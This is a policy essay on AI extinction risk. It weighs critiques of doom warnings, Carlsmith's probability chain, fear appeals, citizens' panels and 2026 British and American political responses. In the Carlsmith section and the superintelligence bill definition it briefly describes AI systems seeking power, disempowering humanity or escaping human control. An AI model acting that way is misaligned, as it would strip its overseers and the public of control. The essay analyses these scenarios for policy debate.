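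There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction draws attention and money away from AI's current harms, and it is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with dangers related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the summit, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. On the summit's first day, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. We don't know what these governments and foundations would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

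If talk of extinction were distracting from present harms, we would expect bills on those harms to stall while hearings on superintelligence multiplied, or regulators to move staff from present harms to superintelligence. Looking only at shares of funding would be misleading, because alarm about extinction could double the whole budget for AI. Work on present harms could then get more money than before, even with a smaller share.

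### A warning that sells the product

The heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement saying that their technology might cause human extinction, and investors gave them more money. Many critics conclude that the warning is a kind of advertisement. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues from the left that the warning promotes AI by implying that a machine able to destroy us all must be powerful enough to deserve an enormous share of society's resources. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), published three weeks later in the business magazine Fortune, makes much the same argument.

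In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. He says the companies also present technical progress as inevitable. Journalists then assume that the people building AI know best, and argue about whether the risk is 5% or 10% instead of asking why anyone should accept the companies' story. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he wrote that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

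Loi and colleagues say that extinction is also a convenient risk for a company to discuss. The company keeps its profits unless AI gets out of control, in which case profits no longer matter. But a rule against a present harm, such as chatbots that manipulate their users, would cost the company money this year.

Insiders reply that the fear is real. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down their fears in public. Samuel Marks, who still works there, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes both. Their testimony is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't rebut Ball's view that insiders can be sincere and wrong.

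Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of extinction had caused hype and investment, and found none. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, as the talk increased, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, since it attracted investors and alarmed people. (One of the seven researchers works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.) Ball himself notes that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who were not selling chatbots, gave similar warnings years ago.

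A warning about extinction can be true even if some executives profit from it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* criticises left-leaning sceptics for reflexively dismissing the September 2026 warnings because doing so fits easily with what they already believe about the industry.

The best test of the theory that extinction warnings are a sales pitch is what a company does when acting on its own warning would go against its interests. The record so far is mixed. TechCentral.ie notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have called for coordination on the pace of AI, but that companies asking governments to take more responsibility often also want a huge expansion of data centres. It also reports that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. A company that warns of extinction while avoiding independent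 tests is behaving as the critics would predict. Support for strict rules is weaker evidence that a company means its warnings, because a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

### Guesses that turn into probabilities

Most stories about extinction have several steps, and each step can sound plausible while the whole story remains unlikely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the steps for AI in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and gave his own probability for each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

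- People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a reasonable cost: 65%
- They have strong incentives to do so: 80%
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%
- Some of these systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%
- They end up disempowering almost all of humanity: 40%
- This is an existential catastrophe: 95%

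Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives about 5%. Four of the steps are more likely than not, so a reader who agrees with each one in turn could easily think the conclusion is likely too.

Small changes in the probabilities also change the result a lot. The product would be 1.6% if every probability were ten points lower, and nearly 13% if every one were ten points higher (with the last capped at 100%). Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within ten points, and Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. But a chain like this can also understate the danger. It covers only one route to disaster, and splitting a story into more steps usually lowers the total because people seldom give any single step a probability close to 100%.

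Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that some of the crucial steps belong to other sciences. In one popular story, AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone. Whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, and AI researchers haven't answered it. If it is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, so he finds it odd that the story leads to alarm about AI rather than to more spending on epidemiology. This is a reasonable complaint, although AI could bring the virus years sooner and leave less time to prepare.

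The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He still defends Coxon against false claims about his career and thinks Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe is useful.

Huw Price, the philosopher who helped found Cambridge's centre on existential risk, thinks sceptics like the *Nature* editors have the standard of proof backwards. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms test many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending one real case home is far worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts require strong proof before convicting, because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty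 one. For extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger is by far the worse error, so those who want to dismiss it need the stronger evidence.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned the night before the 1986 launch that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded and killed its crew of seven. Managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, whereas the engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. (By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.)

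An obvious objection to a low bar is that any risk seems to clear it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a fantastic reward in exchange for a wallet. The chance that he can deliver is minute, but he can always promise a reward large enough that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp, two researchers who had worked in the field, show how easily this problem arises with extinction in their critique of the field, *Democratising Risk* (2024). They cite Bostrom's example of a 1% chance that 10^54 people will one day live. On those numbers, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^40 would be worth a trillion lives.

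Price replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for it are far from tiny. This is a weak answer, because sceptics dispute those probabilities. His case for investigating a risk is stronger, because investigation is cheap. Suppose we value each of eight billion lives at only $1 million. An $80 million research programme then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million. Shutting down an industry at a cost of $8 trillion would need to lower it by 1 in 1,000, so a danger may justify research without justifying a shutdown.

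It is a bad sign when someone demands an expensive measure because nobody can rule out a disaster, without giving any reason to think the disaster likely. Another bad sign is a probability quoted without its definition. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, but Cremer and Kemp note that the media repeatedly report it as the chance of extinction.

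### Fatalism, and disbelief when nothing happens

If people hear often enough that the world is about to end, they may decide that nothing they do matters. The best-known figures come from a 2021 survey about climate change in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. The survey doesn't show that warnings caused this belief, or that the people who held it had stopped trying to help.

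Experiments give a better idea of how frightening messages affect people. In a 2024 study led by Madalina Vlasceanu, researchers tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information increased people's willingness to share a post about the climate more than any other approach, so a campaign that counted only shares would have judged it the most effective. But it also reduced the amount of tedious work people did to get real trees planted.

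An older and much smaller experiment suggests that the way a warning ends affects whether people believe it. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about the terrible effects of global warming. Among students who strongly believed that the world is fair, those whose version ended in disaster became more sceptical of climate change, while those whose version ended with possible solutions became less sceptical.

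Research on the nuclear debate produced a similar result. In the early 1980s Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared people who campaigned against nuclear weapons with survivalists, who were preparing to live through a nuclear war. The campaigners tended to think that people could prevent a war, whereas the survivalists tended to think that they could survive one. The researchers couldn't tell which group somebody belonged to from fear of war alone. This fits research showing that fear appeals work better when they give people something useful to do.

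A warning can also fail years later, when the predicted date passes without a catastrophe. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental policy have quoted him ever since. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and reported in 2021 that the deadline for 48 of them had passed.

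It is hard to measure how much trust such failures destroy. The best data concern tornadoes, where false alarms are common enough to count. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher in parts of the United States where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because people there had learned to ignore the warnings. The effect may not apply to extinction warnings, which people hear far less often.

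The problem is especially awkward for honest forecasters. If the true chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is 10%, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, there is a 90% chance that it won't have happened by 2036, and many people will then say he was wrong. Coxon said only that AI "could" kill us by the end of the decade, but in 2031 few people will remember the "could". Speakers can reduce the damage by saying in advance what they expect to see if they are right and what would change their minds.

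A pollster could detect fatalism by asking people whether the danger is real and whether anyone can prevent it. If more people say yes to the first question while fewer say yes to the second, the warnings are producing despair. The pollster could detect disbelief by asking how much people trust the same experts on other subjects, before and after a well-known deadline passes.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

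Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that most of the famous texts that defined the field share what they call a techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better, the view that adding happy people always makes the world better, and the belief that the far future matters most. They think few people hold all three.

Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology that is physically possible. Most people would probably find it absurd that this puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone.

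Values also affect which remedies people consider. Someone who thinks we must reach technological maturity will hesitate to stop a dangerous technology and look for ways to live with it. Cremer and Kemp's most alarming example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers how to protect a world where anyone could build a weapon of mass destruction. He describes one possibility, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials. Cremer and Kemp also point out that fear of nuclear war has already made the United States less democratic, because one person has the power to launch its weapons.

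Scholars from poorer countries make a related objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods people have in mind when they rank extinction first. It notes that Kenya suffered from disinformation even before modern chatbots, and predicts that the immediate effects of AI will be much more significant in the global South.

Some of these criticisms have good replies. People can object to being killed without wanting a posthuman future, and Swoboda and colleagues note that the current AI debate is mostly about extinction. Much of Cremer and Kemp's chapter also describes the field as it was in 2021. They complain that the field hardly considers stopping dangerous technologies, but some of the best-known campaigners now want to ban superintelligence.

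People can agree that extinction is bad and still disagree about what to give up to avoid it. Loi and colleagues call this an illusion of neutrality. One way to spot it is to take the distant future out of an argument and see whether the policy still makes sense. Independent safety tests for AI still do, because they also protect people alive today, but permanent surveillance to keep open the chance of settling other galaxies does not.

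### Citizens' panels

Cremer and Kemp want ordinary people to deliberate about which risks are worth taking before governments act on experts' advice. Citizens' panels are the most practical way to do this. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who reviewed recombinant DNA research in 1976 were an early example, and Denmark turned the idea into a regular procedure. Its Board of Technology held the first Danish "consensus conference" in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. Panels now differ in size and length, but most follow the same steps:

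1. **Selection.** The organisers invite a large number of people at random, then choose from those who accept so that the panel resembles the population. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, they wrote to 30,000 households. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered, and a computer picked 110 who matched the country on age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and how worried they were about the climate. The Danish panels had about 15 members and at first recruited through newspaper advertisements.
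2. **Evidence.** Members read a balanced briefing and hear from experts who disagree. In Denmark they spent two weekends preparing, wrote their own questions and had a say in which experts would answer them.
3. **Deliberation.** Members question the experts in public, then discuss the answers in small groups. Trained facilitators keep the most confident people from doing all the talking.
4. **Report.** Members write their recommendations themselves and record where they disagree. The Danish experts could correct factual mistakes in the report but couldn't change its conclusions. The panel then presented it to journalists and politicians.

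The Danish panels sometimes changed policy. After the 1987 conference, parliament excluded genetic engineering of animals from its first national programme of biotechnology research. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of the method, reported in 1996 that after a later panel on the human genome, Denmark passed a law against using genetic information in hiring.

Panels on AI have had less effect so far. During Belgium's presidency of the European Union in 2024, 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends from February to April and wrote a report on how Europe should develop and use AI. By the time they finished, the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data assembled a panel of 11 people during the week of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. They attended expert talks and made seven recommendations, including a global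 body to govern AI that would include citizens alongside governments and companies. The government hadn't commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to it.

A panel on extinction should consider trade-offs, such as whether its members would accept slower medical progress in return for a lower risk, or how much surveillance they would tolerate to prevent an engineered pandemic. It shouldn't be asked for the probability that AI escapes human control, because fifteen or a hundred people picked at random can't estimate that. Cremer and Kemp similarly want to separate the science of risk from the ethics. They also hope that diverse groups will make more accurate judgements than experts, citing a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. But the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the model shows far less than people claim for it.

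A small group can also capture a panel, because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing. Sceptics would expect the Future of Life Institute to produce a frightened panel, and campaigners would expect an AI company to produce an unworried one. Organisers can publish everything the members see and let both sides approve the briefing. Because few people accept the invitation, organisers can also select members for a mix of existing views, as the British climate assembly did, so that the panel isn't made up only of people who were already worried.

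Panels can be expensive. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000, and the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which had 150 members and held seven sessions in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million. President Macron promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and his government weakened others. For example, the convention had asked for a referendum on making ecocide a crime, but parliament created a lesser offence. At their last meeting, members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10.

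A government can avoid some of that resentment by saying beforehand exactly how it will respond. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council has chosen subjects for randomly selected panels since 2019. The regional parliament must debate each panel's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

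## Whether public concern moves governments

Governments can ignore opinion polls without explaining why, and most can do the same with citizens' panels. Voters can worry about a danger for years before any minister acts on it. Political scientists have studied why governments take up some worries and not others, and their work helps explain how Britain and the United States responded to the alarm about AI in 2026.

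### How an issue gets onto the agenda

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a government takes an issue seriously when three things that usually develop separately come together. People see a problem they think the government should solve, specialists have a workable policy to offer, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because of an election or a change in the national mood.

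Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows close quickly, so they mostly help people who already have a proposal written. Supporters of public transport in American cities, for example, offered much the same policy first as a solution to traffic jams, then to pollution and then to the energy crisis. The weakness of Kingdon's account is that an open window is much easier to identify after a law has passed than to predict.

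In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that these sudden "focusing events" affect the policy agenda more when an organised group is ready to use them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s without passing a comprehensive law. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes did more damage, but few people lobbied for better preparation, so Congress mostly discussed relief for victims.

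Campaigners against human extinction have to rely on smaller incidents, such as a hacked company or a laboratory leak, and persuade people that these are evidence of a far worse risk.

### Whether ordinary opinion counts

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known evidence that public opinion hardly affects policy. They took 1,779 survey questions that asked Americans about specific changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated the separate influence of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and 43 powerful interest groups.

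When they looked at middle-income preferences alone, the coefficient was 0.64, which means roughly that going from the lowest level of support to the highest raised the chance of the change by 64 percentage points. When they added the affluent and interest groups to the equation, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

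The main statistical criticism is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Their preferences correlate at 0.78 in this data, so the equation estimates each group's separate influence from the questions on which they differ, and small errors in measuring opinion can shift the estimated influence from one group to the other. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reported in 2017 that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the questions. On the other 185, the affluent got the result they wanted 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

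Gilens's case is stronger where the groups disagree more. In an earlier book, he looked at questions on which the two groups' support differed by more than ten points, and found that policy followed the preferences of the affluent and had almost no connection to those of middle-income people. Governments also often do nothing. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

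Other researchers argue that the result depends on salience. Paul Burstein's 2003 literature review found that opinion affects policy more on issues people care about. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 policies across the American states and found that states did what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies win most easily when voters aren't watching, because few people outside the industry understand the details.

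This doesn't prove that raising an issue's salience would change policy, since politicians also make an issue prominent once they have decided to fight over it. Pollsters seldom ask about obscure policies, so the policies Gilens and Page studied were already more prominent than most. But if salience matters, concern about extinction is poorly placed to influence policy, because far more people say they fear extinction than rank it among the country's main problems.

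### The nuclear freeze

The campaign for a nuclear freeze had public attention, a simple proposal and enormous support. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote its founding text in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that had it on the ballot.

Congress responded in part to the campaign for a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 the following May. The resolution would not have bound President Reagan, and the Senate rejected it that autumn. Within weeks of voting for the freeze, the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The two votes let members satisfy both campaigners and the defence industry. The movement faded after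 Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the movement still changed Reagan's policy. In April 1982, a month after senators introduced the freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, offered concessions that no earlier Soviet leader had. The movement probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, but it is unlikely to have produced the treaty without Gorbachev.

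The treaty outlasted public attention by three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019. The freeze organisation merged with an older peace group in 1987 and carried on with far fewer supporters. In 1992, Congress passed a law suspending nuclear tests, which had been part of Forsberg's proposal. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and there were few marches, but some groups and legislators still wanted a test ban and knew how to draft one.

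### Preparedness after COVID-19

COVID-19 focused public attention far more than any campaign could. In April 2020, 45% of Americans told Gallup it was the country's most important problem. Governments spent trillions of dollars on the emergency but found it harder to prepare for the next pandemic.

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress never provided anything close to that. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness but dropped a plan for an independent inquiry like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next year it let parts of the main law on preparedness for health emergencies expire.

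The new office began work in 2023. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, his administration left it with almost no staff. The president couldn't repeal the law that created the office, but he didn't have to staff it.

Countries also spent more than three years negotiating an international pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. They postponed the hardest part, on how to share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them, and the United States had already announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization. That a disaster that killed millions led only to an office without staff and an unfinished treaty is a reason to doubt that a smaller AI accident would lead to lasting government action.

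### Britain

The campaign group ControlAI approached legislators long before most voters had heard of superintelligence. One of its advisers, Leticia García Martínez, wrote that she had briefed more than 70 members of the British, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025, and that very few were up to date on the subject. By December the group had won over at least 100 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, City AM reported in *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Some began to make the case themselves, including the Labour peer Lord Hunt, who argued in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead an international pause.

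Labour had already promised, in its 2024 manifesto, binding regulation for the few companies making the most powerful AI models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that ministers had not introduced a bill more than a year later.

ControlAI therefore already had supporters when the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026. It drafted a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can override or get around the authorities. This definition doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence, but somebody would still have to judge what a system could do before it was built.

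Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to seek an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Without government support, the bill had little chance, because bills from individual MPs rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

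The Jakarta Post argued that the ban mattered less than the change in how politicians described the danger. Once they treat AI as a national security issue, they accept economic costs that they would reject in technology policy and have less patience with voluntary promises.

Parliament's response that autumn was uneven. One Commons committee called for a new regulator with the power to halt risky training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. But a written answer in Nagaraju and Ponsonby's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirmed that the House of Lords had no plans for a regular slot to question ministers about AI. On 19 November, an MP from the small Welsh party Plaid Cymru led the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate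 on regulating advanced AI* (2026).

AI became a priority for Burnham himself at the end of November. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. On 29 November the government's AI Security Institute warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute called this highly uncertain. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs and said AI was at a "tipping point". He also said the speed and nature of the cyberattack showed that the attackers had used AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

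He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. The Budget had already provided £500 million for testing advanced AI and for defences against cyberattacks.

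Later that week an interviewer asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether he agreed with an expert who lay awake thinking about human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He made no promises about extinction and quickly moved on to Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies.

This sequence fits Birkland's account well. The Financial Times said AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July, and the journalist Tom Ough thought it took the cyberattack and the institute's letter to change his mind (both in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The sequence also fits Kingdon's account, since the parliamentarians had suggested using the G20 eleven weeks earlier. But Burnham may not have got the idea from them, because any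 British prime minister planning an international agreement for 2027 would have thought of the G20. He also left out the ban, which was what the parliamentarians wanted most.

### The United States

The boldest American proposal was a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar introduced a matching bill in the House. The bills would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that some offenders could face 20 years in prison. Neither bill got out of committee.

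President Trump preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. In early October, Gizmodo reported, he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The existing federal centre for AI standards had about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

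The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping them in important races. Casar called the results an early tremor of an "AI earthquake" (quoted in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and the totals don't show how many votes the issue of AI changed.

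Local ballots are a better guide to what voters wanted. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Cato is a libertarian think tank that dislikes such restrictions, but it is right that a cluster of votes in one state doesn't show what the whole country thinks about data centres, let alone superintelligence.

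Campaign spending did not settle the argument either. Public First, which favours stricter AI rules and is partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Its rival Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates were in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October the industry's groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

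TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders planned to revive his bill in January, when the new Congress meets. Even if every Democrat voted for it, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A milder law may have better prospects. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would require independent safety tests, allow the government to block unsafe models and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes a message in which Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts.

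### Statements, agreements, laws and bodies

By early December the responses in the two countries looked like this:

| Kind of response | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Burnham's "tipping point" warning, Narayan's worry about extinction, the letter from over 70 parliamentarians | Sanders's speech calling AI a national emergency, Democrats' claims of a mandate |
| Voluntary agreements | Companies let the AI Security Institute test models if they choose. The Manchester Compact is still a plan | The White House accord with six companies |
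| Laws | None on superintelligence. The government opposed Sobel's bill | No federal law on superintelligence. California and New York had passed laws on advanced AI before September |
| Permanent bodies | The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has no legal powers over companies. A prime minister can dissolve the new cabinet committee | The federal centre for AI standards is small. A president can disband the Super Intelligence Force. The proposed department exists only in a bill |

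Almost everything new since September is in the first two rows. That isn't surprising after three months, since the Oil Pollution Act took more than a year even with an oil-covered coastline on television. But a politician who loses interest can stop making statements without penalty, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead. The freeze resolution was also a statement, and the same politicians still funded new missiles.

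### Quiet persuasion and mass pressure

ControlAI's experience is the best argument for persuading legislators privately. A few employees built its support in Parliament for far less than a national advertising campaign would cost. Private briefings work even when the public pays little attention to an issue, and legislators of different parties can agree before the subject becomes partisan. Legislators may also know less than campaigners assume. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by campaigners for a halt, argues that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the threat, and collects statements from American politicians who already worry about it.

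If Gilens and Page are right, it makes sense to talk to powerful people directly, but companies can do the same with more lobbyists and money. Many of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers or members of the House of Lords, who can sign a letter without having to find money or risk angering an American president. The government refused their request for a ban.

Mass pressure makes it politically riskier for governments to refuse a demand, and the threat of losing a seat also influences politicians who would never accept a briefing. The nuclear freeze movement lost a House vote by two votes, then won one by 129 within nine months, after an election. In 2026, residents who opposed data centres won binding local votes, which no campaign against superintelligence has done.

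A mass movement may settle for cheaper electricity instead of safer AI. It also tends to become associated with one political party, which could make a ban harder to pass whenever the other party holds power. And its influence depends on public attention, which rarely lasts as long as it takes to write and enforce a law.

Private persuasion is more useful before a focusing event, when campaigners need sponsors and a draft bill, than just afterwards, when public pressure can stop ministers from offering a statement and waiting for coverage to fade. In Britain, campaigners had sponsors and a draft ready by September, but few voters were demanding a ban on superintelligence, so Burnham could reject one without much fear of losing votes.

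## The case for a standing institution and the choices in designing one

A standing institution would pay people to keep looking for extreme risks after almost everyone else has lost interest, and to publish what they find.

### Why departments miss extreme risks

In Britain, each government department assesses the risks in its own area, and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, combines the results. This works for floods because officials know which department is responsible and learn from previous floods. A nuclear winter would involve the defence, farming, energy and health departments, but none of them has an obvious duty to plan for it.

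Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, argue that leaving such risks to individual departments will never be enough. Daily work crowds out slow or unlikely dangers. Every department thinks its own risks are important, so someone outside the departments has to compare the risks before deciding where the money should go. Departments also seldom look for dangers that the government itself creates. They write about New Zealand, whose pandemic plan dealt only with influenza. Its decision-makers hadn't considered closing the border and quarantining arrivals, which turned out to be their most effective measures against Covid-19.

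A one-off inquiry can look across departments, but it ends. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) came from a committee that questioned 85 witnesses, read part of the government's confidential risk assessment and disbanded after reporting. The minister responsible changed while the committee was still at work. The first, Penny Mordaunt, had said that the government needed to follow Oxford's research on threats to humanity, according to *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. When a minister leaves, that personal interest is lost. In New Zealand, a series of reports on risk stopped when the science adviser behind it left office and the government changed.

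In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (in Cargill and John's *The Long View*, 2021), John and MacAskill attribute short-sighted policy to politicians' lack of good information about the future, their greater concern for people alive now, and elections, news cycles and budgets that reward quick results. A research body helps most directly with the lack of information. If it also reports publicly, neglecting a risk becomes more embarrassing for the government. Boyd and Wilson call transparency a "commitment device", because a government that has disclosed a risk must either deal with it or openly accept it.

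British officials had ranked a pandemic among the most serious security risks for a decade before Covid-19, yet the country was still unprepared, which complicates the case for a standing institution. A body that only listed dangers might have changed very little, but it might have done more if it had checked whether the plans would work and said publicly when they wouldn't. The Lords committee therefore asked for audits of the country's preparations as well as better analysis.

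### What prevention is worth

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. Ord's much lower figure for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000, covers only wars from which humanity never recovers.

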